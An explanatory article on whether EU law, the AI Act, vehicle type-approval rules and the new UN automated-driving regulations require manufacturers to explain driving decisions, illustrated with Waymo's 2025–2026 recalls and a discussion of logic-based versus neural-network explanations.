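# Explainability requirements for AI in vehicles under EU law and automotive safety standards, and whether formal logic can meet them

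## What does it mean to explain a driving decision?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task for a sustained period, within set conditions or everywhere. Explainability is an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way people can understand. Manufacturers that want to sell automated vehicles in the European Union have to look for explanation duties in the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence), the rules under which authorities approve vehicles for sale, and the engineering standards for vehicle safety. Driver-assistance systems, which leave a human in charge, raise many of the same questions on a smaller scale.

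Events in California in November 2026 show how such questions arise. On 5 November, three driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Similar incidents in May had already led to one restriction and corrective action. The department complained of "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo's subsequent recall papers list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October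 and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo says that none of them involved a collision or an injury.

Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure is evidence of how safe the cars are on average, but it doesn't explain why three of them drove into the same closure, or what would prevent a fourth from doing the same. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo said publicly in November that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and that a remedy is still in development. The regulator already had a description of the event, and this statement does little to explain why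 it happened.

### The stages of an automated driving system

Engineers have traditionally split the driving task into stages, with the results of each used by the next. Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of things in the scene, such as a cyclist, a lane edge or a red light. Alongside it, localisation works out where the car is on its map. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Control turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. Machine learning can do some or all of this. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) lists localisation, scene understanding, path planning, control and interaction with the user among the functions that AI models perform in automated vehicles.

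An error in an early stage can cause strange behaviour in a later one. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described an example to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing then computed that they were blocking the bus, and drove on. The feature for getting out of the way was old and had not caused this problem before; the new prediction method triggered it. An onlooker would have seen a car ignore the bus's stop sign, but could not have guessed that the cause was a faulty prediction of what the bus was about to do.

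This is a good explanation because it is specific, causal, and useful enough that Waymo's engineers could write a fix, which reached the whole fleet by 17 November 2025. It may also be incomplete. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation came after Waymo said it had installed it.

For the construction zones, Waymo's fullest account concerns the spring of 2026. In April its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) puts the defect down to the system wrongly giving priority to dodging other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Everything hangs on the "and/or". A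 car that fails to recognise a work zone has a perception fault. A car that recognises the zone and enters it anyway, to avoid something else, has a planning fault, and the two call for different repairs. Waymo's update changed both recognition and priorities. The form also has a separate field for the cause of the defect, and it holds no entry. (The November incidents may have had another origin altogether.)

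Some developers no longer divide the software into stages. They train one neural network end to end to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, which training adjusts step by step until the outputs match the examples, usually recordings of driving. With this design, no stage discards information that a later one might have needed, and nobody has to decide in advance what a street scene consists of. But it also removes the hand-over points between stages, where an engineer could check whether the software had detected a closed lane. Many designs lie in between, with separate networks for separate stages or one network that also produces a readable, intermediate list of objects. Even in fully staged designs, perception is normally a neural network, so the stages help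 an engineer find where an error arose but do not explain what happened inside the network that made it.

### Five terms and one braking event

Writing on this subject uses five similar-sounding terms, two of which have definitions in published standards that the International Transport Forum reproduces. ISO/IEC 22989, an international vocabulary for AI, defines explainability as a system's ability to express important factors that influence its results in a form humans can understand. DIN SPEC 92001-3, a German specification, defines interpretability as the property that people can assign meanings to the system's elements or features. Transparency is broader than either and means that information about a system, its limits and its operation is available to those who need it. Traceability is a documented link from each safety requirement to the design, code, test or record that meets it.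 Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision.

Suppose a car in automated mode is travelling at 40 km/h on a city street and brakes hard just before a pedestrian crossing. A woman has stepped off the kerb, and at the same moment the brake lights of the van in front have come on. The car's screen shows "Pedestrian ahead".

The on-screen message provides explainability because it gives a factor behind the result in words anyone can read. Interpretability concerns the inside of the software. An engineer can point to a quantity in the planner that stands for the distance to the pedestrian and say what it means, but cannot do this if the planner works with several thousand numbers that correspond to nothing in the street, whatever the screen shows. Transparency would cover facts that hold whether or not the car ever brakes, for instance that the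 system is unreliable in heavy snow and that its makers approved it only for roads below a certain speed. Traceability lets an auditor start from the requirement "give way to pedestrians at crossings" and follow the paperwork to the part of the design that implements it, the tests that exercised it and the log of this particular stop.

Faithfulness is harder to establish because the message alone doesn't show it. An engineer might replay the recording with the woman edited out and find that the system brakes just as hard. That alone proves little, since the woman and the van might each have been reason enough to brake. But if the engineer then restores the woman and turns off the van's brake lights, and the car does not brake, the message on the screen was false. A passenger could easily miss the error, because the message was clear, prompt and believable, and looking up and seeing the woman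 would have seemed to confirm it.

Definitions differ on whether a message that gives a false reason for a driving decision counts as an explanation. The ISO/IEC definition refers to factors that influence the result, which excludes such a message, but it provides no test for whether a factor had that influence. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), defines an explanation as information that someone presents intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. A false reason can meet this definition, so an auditor needs the stricter ISO/IEC one.

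### Who asks, and for what

An authority that decides on a vehicle type before it can be sold asks how the manufacturer built and tested the system, since there is no braking event yet to explain. It wants to know which hazards the engineers considered, what data they trained the system on, what happened in the tests and what they did about the failures. Manufacturers often set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Explaining how a system was built and tested is a separate task from explaining a single decision, and doing one does not accomplish the other. Sataua reports that California's restriction stays in force until Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Even a perfect reconstruction of 5 November would not meet that condition,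 and test results, however extensive, would not explain why those three cars went in.

Omeiza and colleagues divide the people who ask for explanations into three groups: end users and society at large; technical staff; and regulators and insurers. Each group has a different question about the braking event.

| Who asks | The question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which stage produced the braking, and will it happen again? | Full recordings, the output of each stage, replays with one thing changed |
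| Approval authority | Does this vehicle type deal safely with crossings in general? | Design documents, test results, requirements traced to evidence |
| Accident investigator | What did the system detect, when, and what did it do next? | A time-stamped record that survives the crash |
| Court | Did the vehicle break a rule, and who answers for it? | Evidence that experts on both sides can check |
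| Operator | Should the fleet keep using this street tonight? | A fast comparison with other cars and earlier events |
| Passenger | What is happening, and am I safe? | One short message, at once |

These needs conflict. An operator often has to act before anybody has an explanation. On 19 May 2026, for example, the day after the seven cars drove between the cones, Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until its engineers could find the root causes. A passenger has even less time. In an account printed by The Washington Times (2026), Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area cars, recalled that it "started freaking out" as it neared a point where the lanes merged. A ranked list of sensor inputs would not have helped Slade, while an engineer would need more than a reassuring sentence on a screen.

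Investigators have the least evidence to work with. In their survey, Omeiza and colleagues cite the "Molly problem", a thought experiment from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. An empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no witnesses. The car's record of what it observed and which road rules and signs it acted on may be the best evidence available. Omeiza and colleagues add that perception, planning and control may involve several different parties, so it can be unclear to a court who is responsible unless the record shows which part went wrong.

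### Predicates, rules and inferences

One way to get such a record is to have the system decide by explicit logic. Three ideas are enough to follow how that works. A predicate is a symbolic statement that is true or false of the scene, such as "lane 3 is closed". A rule joins predicates with an "if" and a "then". An inference is the step that applies a rule to known facts and yields a new statement. For a lane that road workers have coned off, the reasoning might run like this:

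- Fact: a row of cones runs across lane 3.
- Rule 1: if a row of cones runs across a lane, that lane is closed.
- Rule 2: if a lane is closed, the car must not enter it.
- Inference from the fact and rule 1: lane 3 is closed.
- Inference from that result and rule 2: the car must not enter lane 3.

A third rule might say that the car should move into the next lane if debris lies ahead. With debris in lane 2, the rules would conflict, so the designers must have decided which takes priority. A record from such a system would make Waymo's "and/or" easy to resolve. If the fact about the cones is missing from the record, perception failed, and if the fact is there but the debris rule took priority, the priorities were wrong. Waymo's filings do not show whether its software contains rules like these, so this example only illustrates what such a record could add.

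A neural network that made the same choice would leave nothing comparable. It gets from the camera image to the path through millions of multiplications and additions, none of which can be read as "lane 3 is closed". To explain the output, an engineer applies a separate method afterwards, which produces a post-hoc explanation such as a heat map of the image or a ranking of the inputs. A heat map that highlights the cones suggests that they affected the path. It does not show whether the network treated them as the edge of a forbidden lane or as obstacles to steer between, which is what one would want to know about 18 May. Since the map comes from a different calculation from the one that steered the car, somebody also has to check its faithfulness, much as the engineer did with the woman and the van.

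The logical record explains the decision only if the rules chose the action. If a neural network steers and the rules only describe what it did, the record is also a post-hoc explanation. The record depends on grounding, too, which is the step that turns sensor data into predicates. If a perception network misses the cones, the car can drive into the work zone even though every later inference is valid. The record then correctly shows that the fact was absent, but explaining why it was absent requires explaining the neural network.

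It is also not always obvious when a predicate should count as true. Waymo's other recall of November 2026 followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked the officer from view. A rule to obey a police officer's signal to stop is easy to write, but somebody still has to decide whether, and for how long, "an officer has signalled stop" remains true once the car can no longer see the officer.

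## Does the EU AI Act require manufacturers to explain driving decisions?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) does not directly require manufacturers to explain driving decisions. It classifies software that steers or brakes a car as high-risk, and high-risk systems normally carry duties of documentation, logging, transparency and human oversight. But Article 2(2) exempts vehicle systems from those duties. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes certain vehicle rules. This requirement binds the Commission, not manufacturers, so a passenger cannot rely on it to find out why a car braked.

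### Why driving software counts as high-risk

Article 6(1), which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces in its original form, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third party to assess the product before it goes on the market.

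Cars need outside assessment. Before selling a new model in the EU, a manufacturer must obtain type approval, an authority's certification that the vehicle type meets the legal requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discuss outside assessment mostly in terms of notified bodies, the testing organisations that certify products such as lifts. But they also accept "equivalent mechanisms", and a public authority is at least as independent of the manufacturer as a testing firm.

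Driving software is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to tighten this wording. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent harm to people or property, or to make such harm less likely or less serious. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only the non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation, convenience and the like. Article 6(1b) reverses this exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

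The Commission's draft gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component because a system that steers unexpectedly can cause a collision. This reasoning applies even if a manufacturer sells lane keeping as a comfort feature, which is not a safety function. The draft appeared two months before the amendment, and Article 6(1b) preserves its reasoning. An automated driving system also qualifies because its failure endangers people, even though its purpose is automation rather than safety.

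### What Article 2(2) leaves in force

Section A of Annex I covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and high-risk AI in those products must meet the Act's requirements in full. Section B covers sectors with their own approval regimes, including aviation, railways, ships' equipment, tractors, motorcycles and cars. The two entries for cars are Regulation (EU) 2018/858, on the approval of motor vehicles, and Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, on their general safety.

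For high-risk systems in Section B products, Article 2(2) now provides that "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply". Article 6(1) is the classification test. Articles 102 to 109 amend sector-specific laws, Article 110 covers collective actions by consumers, Article 111 covers systems already on the market, and Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act. None of them requires a manufacturer to explain anything. Article 2(2) leaves out Articles 8 to 15, which contain the substantive requirements for high-risk systems, as well as Article 50 on transparency towards the public, Article 86 on the right to an explanation and Article 99 on fines.

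Article 60a, which the 2026 amendment introduced, comes closest to applying the substantive requirements to cars. It lets member states allow real-world tests of Section B systems to check whether they conform to Articles 8 to 15. The developer must agree a testing plan with the authority. A country that runs such a scheme could therefore test on public roads whether an automated car meets the Act's transparency article, before vehicle law contains any such requirement. But participation is voluntary for both countries and manufacturers.

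### The instruction to the Commission

The requirements could reach cars indirectly, through Articles 107 and 109. According to the European Commission's *Article 107*, the Act adds a sentence to Regulation 2018/858. Under this sentence, when the Commission adopts delegated acts under Article 5(3) of that Regulation concerning AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15) "shall be taken into account". Delegated acts are rules that the Commission makes under powers from Parliament and the member states. Article 5(3) lets it update the list of technical acts that vehicles must comply with.

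The European Commission's *Article 109* uses the same wording for Regulation 2019/2144, where it applies to implementing acts under Article 11(2). These acts set detailed specifications for automated vehicles, including for systems that replace the driver's control.

This leaves a gap for driver assistance. Articles 6 and 7 of Regulation 2019/2144 cover drowsiness warnings and emergency lane keeping. If the Commission uses its powers under those articles to revise the technical rules for these systems, Article 109 does not apply, and Article 107 applies only if the Commission also updates the list in Regulation 2018/858. In 2026, the European Union closed a similar gap in the aviation regulation by adding the "taken into account" formula to seven more articles, which it called a technical correction, but it did not make a similar correction for cars.

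A duty to take something into account is worded less strongly than some other duties in the 2026 amendment. On several matters, the Commission must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives. The wording for machinery is stronger still. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly, but the Commission must write new health and safety requirements into machinery law. Those must "ensure" that the AI Act's requirements "are reflected", and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

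The AI Act sets no deadline for changing vehicle law and requires no particular result. The Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 into account only when it adopts a new vehicle act, and it doesn't have to adopt one. If it adopted one and ignored those articles, it would breach this duty, and the EU courts might annul the new act if someone challenged it. If it studied the transparency requirement and concluded, with reasons, that the approval rules already did enough, it would probably have complied. Recital 49 of the AI Act supports this weaker reading. Under it, the Commission should respect the particular features of each sector and not interfere with existing approval and enforcement arrangements.

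According to Recital 27 of the amendment, the sectoral acts "will, in due course, incorporate requirements corresponding to" those in Articles 8 to 15. Recitals explain a law but are not binding, and this one sets no deadline. Whether any vehicle act has incorporated the requirements yet depends on the approval rules themselves.

### What Articles 11 to 14 would add

If the Commission carried them over in full, four of the articles would be relevant to explanation. Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies, and this must be ready before the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV of the Act, the documentation must include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the test results. Authorities can use it to understand how the manufacturer built the system. An investigator could learn from it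 what the planner was supposed to do at crossings, but not what the planner did at a particular crossing.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and support monitoring after sale. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what must be recorded, including the input data that led to a match, but it has no such list for driving. A log that recorded hard braking at 14:03 and a pedestrian within range could well satisfy Article 12 without showing whether the car braked for the pedestrian or for a van in front.

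Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Nobody can interpret a braking command in the fraction of a second before a car's brakes engage, so in practice oversight means knowing beforehand when the system is likely to fail, and being able to take over or bring the car to a safe stop.

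### Does Article 13 require a reason for each decision?

People who believe that the Act requires explainable AI usually have Article 13 in mind. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Whether this amounts to a requirement for explanations depends on what "interpret" means. One could argue that nobody can interpret a car's hard stop without knowing what caused it, and Article 14 does mention "interpretation tools and methods".

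The rest of Article 13 makes that reading hard to defend. Most of the article lists what the instructions for use must contain, such as the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may become dangerous. The instructions must describe the system's technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A manufacturer whose system has no such capability can argue that it has nothing to describe.

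Lawmakers also used the word "explanation" elsewhere in the Act when they wanted to require one. Article 86 gives certain people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". The new Article 75a lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, order companies to explain their AI systems. (The Office's main group of cases covers systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, but it excludes systems related to Annex I products, which include cars.) Article 13 is better read as requiring information that helps a deployer make sense of outputs in general, and a manual written once, before sale, could supply most of it.

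Waymo has admitted that its cars may enter closed freeway lanes. Article 13 would require the instructions to disclose this because it is a known circumstance that may lead to a risk. A fleet operator could then, for instance, avoid freeways with night-time roadworks. But the warning would not explain why a car entered a particular closed lane.

Article 13 also requires providers to give the information only to deployers. A provider is whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Someone using a lane-keeping system while driving their own car to the supermarket is therefore not a deployer. If the Commission copied Article 13 word for word into vehicle law, the manufacturer would owe that driver nothing under it. A courier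 company whose vans had the same system would be a deployer, and so would a robotaxi operator. A company like Waymo, which develops the system and runs the fleet, would be both provider and deployer, so it would owe the information to itself. Passengers and pedestrians would not be deployers in any of these cases.

A vehicle rule would therefore have to replace "deployer" with "driver" or "owner" to help private drivers. The Commission can make this change, since taking a requirement into account also allows it to improve on that requirement.

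### Why the right to an explanation does not reach driving

Article 86 has the strongest wording on explanation in the Act. It lets a person demand an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a rejected job applicant could ask how a CV-sorting program affected the outcome.

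Article 2(2) already excludes driving systems from Article 86, but Article 86 would not cover them anyway. Article 86 applies only to systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, whereas driving systems are high-risk because of Annex I. Point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, such as a system that controls signals, and Article 86 expressly excludes that point.

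Article 86 is also written for cases where a person or organisation decides something after receiving an output. When an empty car brakes too late, no deployer has considered and accepted the planner's recommendation, so the girl in the "Molly problem" could not use the article to find out why the car hit her.

### Five systems in one car

A modern car may contain several AI systems with very different legal positions, and the ones that drive have the fewest direct duties.

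| System | Status under the Act | Direct duties | Indirect route through vehicle rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | High-risk under Article 6(1), because a malfunction endangers people | No duty to explain | Article 107 |
| A robotaxi's planner | High-risk under Article 6(1), because a malfunction endangers people | No duty to explain | Articles 107 and 109 |
| Drowsiness detection | High-risk under Article 6(1), because its purpose is to prevent accidents | No duty to explain | Article 107; also Article 109 if it checks whether the driver of an automated car can take over |
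| Emotion recognition for comfort | High-risk under Annex III; banned in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons | Articles 8 to 15 from December 2027; professional users must inform the people exposed to it | None |
| Voice assistant with no influence on driving | Not high-risk | Article 50: disclose that it is AI unless this is obvious, and mark synthetic speech | None |

Drowsiness detection and emotion recognition may use the same camera. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect tired drivers to prevent accidents. A camera that notices drooping eyelids and sounds an alarm is therefore a vehicle safety component. If the same camera infers that the driver is angry and puts on calmer music, it is doing emotion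 recognition, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists as a high-risk use.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people. Software that chooses music may well do so if it builds up a record of one driver's moods, in which case it would not qualify for the exemption, however trivial its purpose. Article 5 bans an employer from using such a system to judge its lorry drivers' moods unless it has a genuine safety reason. If an employer with such a reason takes a driver off a shift because of the reading, that driver might be able to demand an explanation under Article 86. Of the systems in the table, this one is therefore the most likely to give someone a right to an explanation, even though it plays no part in steering or braking.

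The Act does not settle which duties apply when an emotion recognition system is also a safety component, such as one that detects rage and limits the car's speed. For Section A products, the 2026 amendment specifies which assessment procedure applies when a system also falls under Annex III, but it has no equivalent rule for Section B products. A manufacturer could argue that Article 2(2) removes nearly every duty, while a regulator could argue that the Annex III duties remain because they have a separate basis.

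Voice assistants come under the transparency duties in Article 50, for which the Commission published guidelines on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). The provider must design the assistant so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic speech in a form that machines can detect. If a passenger asks why the car has just stopped and the assistant replies that there was a pedestrian ahead, Article 50 does not require that answer to be true.

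Giving the assistant more control over the car could even reduce the duties that apply to it directly under the Act. If it can order a lane change, its malfunction might endanger people, which would make it a safety component of the car. Read literally, Article 2(2) would then exclude Article 50 along with the Act's other direct duties. It is hard to believe that lawmakers intended this, and a court might well avoid the result.

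### When the rules apply, and a common misreading

The 2026 amendment moved several dates, so older timelines are unreliable. These are the ones that matter for cars:

- 2 February 2025: the scope rules, the definitions and the first bans, including the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces.
- 27 July 2026: Articles 102 to 110, including the instructions to the Commission about vehicle rules.
- 2 August 2026: the Act's general starting date, which covers Articles 50 and 60a.
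- 2 December 2026: the deadline for marking synthetic content from systems that were on the market before 2 August.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, such as emotion recognition.
- 2 August 2028: Article 6(1), and the high-risk duties for products in Section A of Annex I.

The instructions to the Commission already apply, although driving software will not formally be high-risk until August 2028. They apply because Articles 107 and 109 refer to "safety components" rather than high-risk systems, and the definition of a safety component took effect in 2025.

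The last date causes the most confusion. Barnes & Thornburg, a US law firm, told readers that "systems subject to product regulation must comply by August 2, 2028". The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the same date for AI in products covered by Annex I, without separating Section A from Section B. Both statements are right about lifts and medical devices, which fall under Section A, but neither mentions cars, which fall under Section B. A reader who finds the vehicle regulations in Annex I is likely to conclude, as some guides wrongly do, that carmakers face the full set of duties in August 2028.

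The mistaken guides confuse the date a rule takes effect with the systems it covers. Article 113 sets the date on which the high-risk chapter takes effect. Article 2(2) determines which systems the chapter covers, and it leaves out Section B products except for the classification test. The European Commission's draft guidelines make the same distinction, although their list of articles predates the amendment. A lane-keeping system will therefore become legally high-risk on 2 August 2028, but its manufacturer will have no new duty to explain it. A manufacturer that followed the mistaken guides would prepare an EU declaration of conformity and Article 13 instructions that the Act does not require, and might give too little attention to the approval rules that do apply.

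### Should vehicles stay outside the main rules?

The VDA, the German automotive industry association, favours leaving vehicles to sectoral law. The main argument is that carmakers already need an authority's approval, and a second set of requirements for the same software could create duplicate paperwork or conflicting demands. EU lawmakers accepted a similar argument for machinery in 2026, citing overlaps between the AI Act and machinery law as a reason for moving machinery to Section B.

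The Act's wording also suits driving badly. Article 13 is written for a deployer who reads an output and then decides how to use it, such as a recruiter with a ranked list of candidates. It fits a car that brakes by itself much less well. Vehicle specialists could write something more precise, but the Act's technical standards would have given them little help. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared. Without such standards, a carmaker would have to guess how transparent a planner must be to count as "sufficiently transparent".

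However, the Act addresses risks that rules for brakes and steering columns may miss. Recital 37 of the 2026 amendment lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency as risks specific to AI. It also states that the Act's requirements complement the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them". It refers to all of Annex I, including the vehicle regulations, so the lawmakers did not regard duplication as inevitable.

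The comparison with machinery is a stronger argument against the present arrangement. When machinery moved to Section B, the European Union set the August 2028 deadline "to avoid a legal gap". It also required machinery law to reflect the Act's articles on quality management, logging, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, none of which Articles 107 and 109 mention. Vehicle law may already cover some of this, but the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to check by any particular date. Concerns about overlap are a good reason to put AI requirements into vehicle law instead of applying two laws side by side, but they don't justify leaving the date open, since machinery has both its own rules and a deadline.

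If cars were moved to Section A, manufacturers would have to produce fuller documentation, logs and instructions, which would help authorities and fleet operators. But manufacturers would not have to give a reason for any particular stop or turn, and a private driver would still not be a deployer. Lawmakers who want people to be able to find out why a car acted as it did will have to add that duty to the law. Vehicle law is probably the better place for it, because approval authorities already examine the cars.

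## What must manufacturers record and disclose for approval and after a crash?

Manufacturers must explain to an approval authority how an automated driving system works and why they consider it safe. They must also fit a recorder that logs when the system was driving and what it did. They do not have to explain why the system chose a particular path, though one field in the EU's recorder comes close to recording a reason. After a crash, product liability law can force a manufacturer to hand over its records. It can also let an injured person win a claim even if nobody knows why the car behaved as it did.

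### What the approval authority receives

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the EU's technical rules for driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Cars that keep their lane on a motorway and hand control back to a driver come under UN Regulation No. 157 instead.

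A manufacturer applying for approval prepares three sets of documents. A short information document becomes part of the approval. A longer documentation package goes to the authority, which must keep it available for at least ten years after production ends. The hazard analysis and other confidential material stay with the manufacturer, which must let the authority inspect them and keep them for the same period.

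The package must explain the system's functions, its control strategies and its safety concept, meaning the measures that keep risk acceptable with or without a fault. The manufacturer must also list every input the system senses and describe how each one affects its behaviour. This is probably the most demanding explanation duty in the Regulation. If a planner uses the measured distance to a pedestrian, an engineer can describe what happens as that distance shrinks. If a single neural network turns camera images into steering commands, it isn't obvious what a good description would be, because one pixel has no fixed effect on the steering. The manufacturer could treat the whole image as one input and write that the car steers by it, which is true but explains almost nothing. The Regulation does not set a level of detail, so the authority has to decide whether to accept such an answer.

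The confidential analysis must cover the decision-making process behind the car's manoeuvres, as well as situations in which the system misinterprets its surroundings. The best available explanation of a system's behaviour may therefore be held at the manufacturer's offices, open to the authority's assessors but not to the public. The assessors use spot checks to establish that the argument for the safety concept is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer has put it into practice. They must be competent in the vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448.

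The authority also tests the vehicle by simulating faults in individual components and by conducting or watching tests with crossing pedestrians, blocked lanes and, where the system may encounter them, roadworks marked by signs and cones. Each test covers one particular situation, such as a single arrangement of cones, so the authority still needs the documents to judge whether the car would cope with a different one.

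Much of the assessment concerns risk across a whole fleet. The Regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice. The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, which covers the processes and training it uses to manage safety from design to scrapping. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check at any time that the company still qualifies, and must withdraw the certificate if the company does not immediately address major failings.

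Owners receive an operating manual that describes the system's functions, the conditions it cannot handle and what to do when it fails. This gives private owners more than Article 13 of the AI Act would, because they would not count as "deployers" under the Act. The manual must also contain instructions for passengers, but the manufacturer does not have to make it available to them. Inside the vehicle, passengers must get the information they need for safety. The system must signal to them when it has a major failure and when it is going to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. It does not have to give them a reason for an ordinary manoeuvre such as braking or changing lanes.

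### What changed in March 2026

The consolidated version of 24 March 2026 includes the changes made by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which mostly concern valet parking. Until then, manufacturers could sell driverless vehicles only under a small-series scheme, which allowed at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type in the EU per year. The European Commission wanted to lift this limit for valet parking first, and thought it needed more detailed safety requirements before doing so.

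A car parking itself may now drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. The manufacturer must state the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers then place an object of that size behind bends, on ramps and in parking spaces. This disclosure is useful because it gives the authority a specific limit on perception to check, but it does not require anyone to explain how the system tells a small child from a bollard.

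The amendment also extends the safety management system, which previously had to include arrangements with suppliers, to cover arrangements with any organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or deploying the automated driving system, such as a car park operator. For valet parking, the manual must name the people responsible for each safety role, but the manufacturer remains solely responsible for meeting the new requirements. This should make it easier for an investigator to establish who was supposed to do what, one of the problems Omeiza and colleagues raised in connection with Molly.

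The amendment's recitals and articles do not mention the AI Act, but the Commission adopted the amendment on 3 March 2026, before its duty to take the Act's requirements into account in such rules began on 27 July.

The Regulation already requires documentation, logs and instructions, so the Commission could argue that little needs to change when it next amends the Regulation. That argument is weaker for training data, which Article 10 of the AI Act covers. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must document the data it used to validate its simulation models, including the quality of that data, but the Regulation has no comparable passage about the recordings used to train the perception network. If those recordings contained hardly any wheelchair users, the standard documents might not reveal it, even though the Regulation lists wheelchair users among the people to whom a vehicle may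 have to respond.

### What the UN rules add, and when they will bind

The EU will probably not rely on its own rules alone for long. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, adopted Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, both on automated driving (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). The two share a technical basis but have different legal effects (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and they recognise one another's approvals. A GTR is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can use in their own rules.

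Neither text binds manufacturers by itself yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, starting a six-month objection period. The Regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object, and it will enter into force on the day of its adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It will not bind countries that object or give notice that they will not apply it from the date it enters into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which does not fit this procedure.

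According to Inside Global Tech, the EU is expected to bring the Regulation into its approval rules soon after adoption. The Regulation would then affect many more cars than Regulation 2022/1426 does, because it also covers systems that drive on a motorway and later return control to a person. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes a slower route for the GTR. Each country is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it concludes that it cannot.

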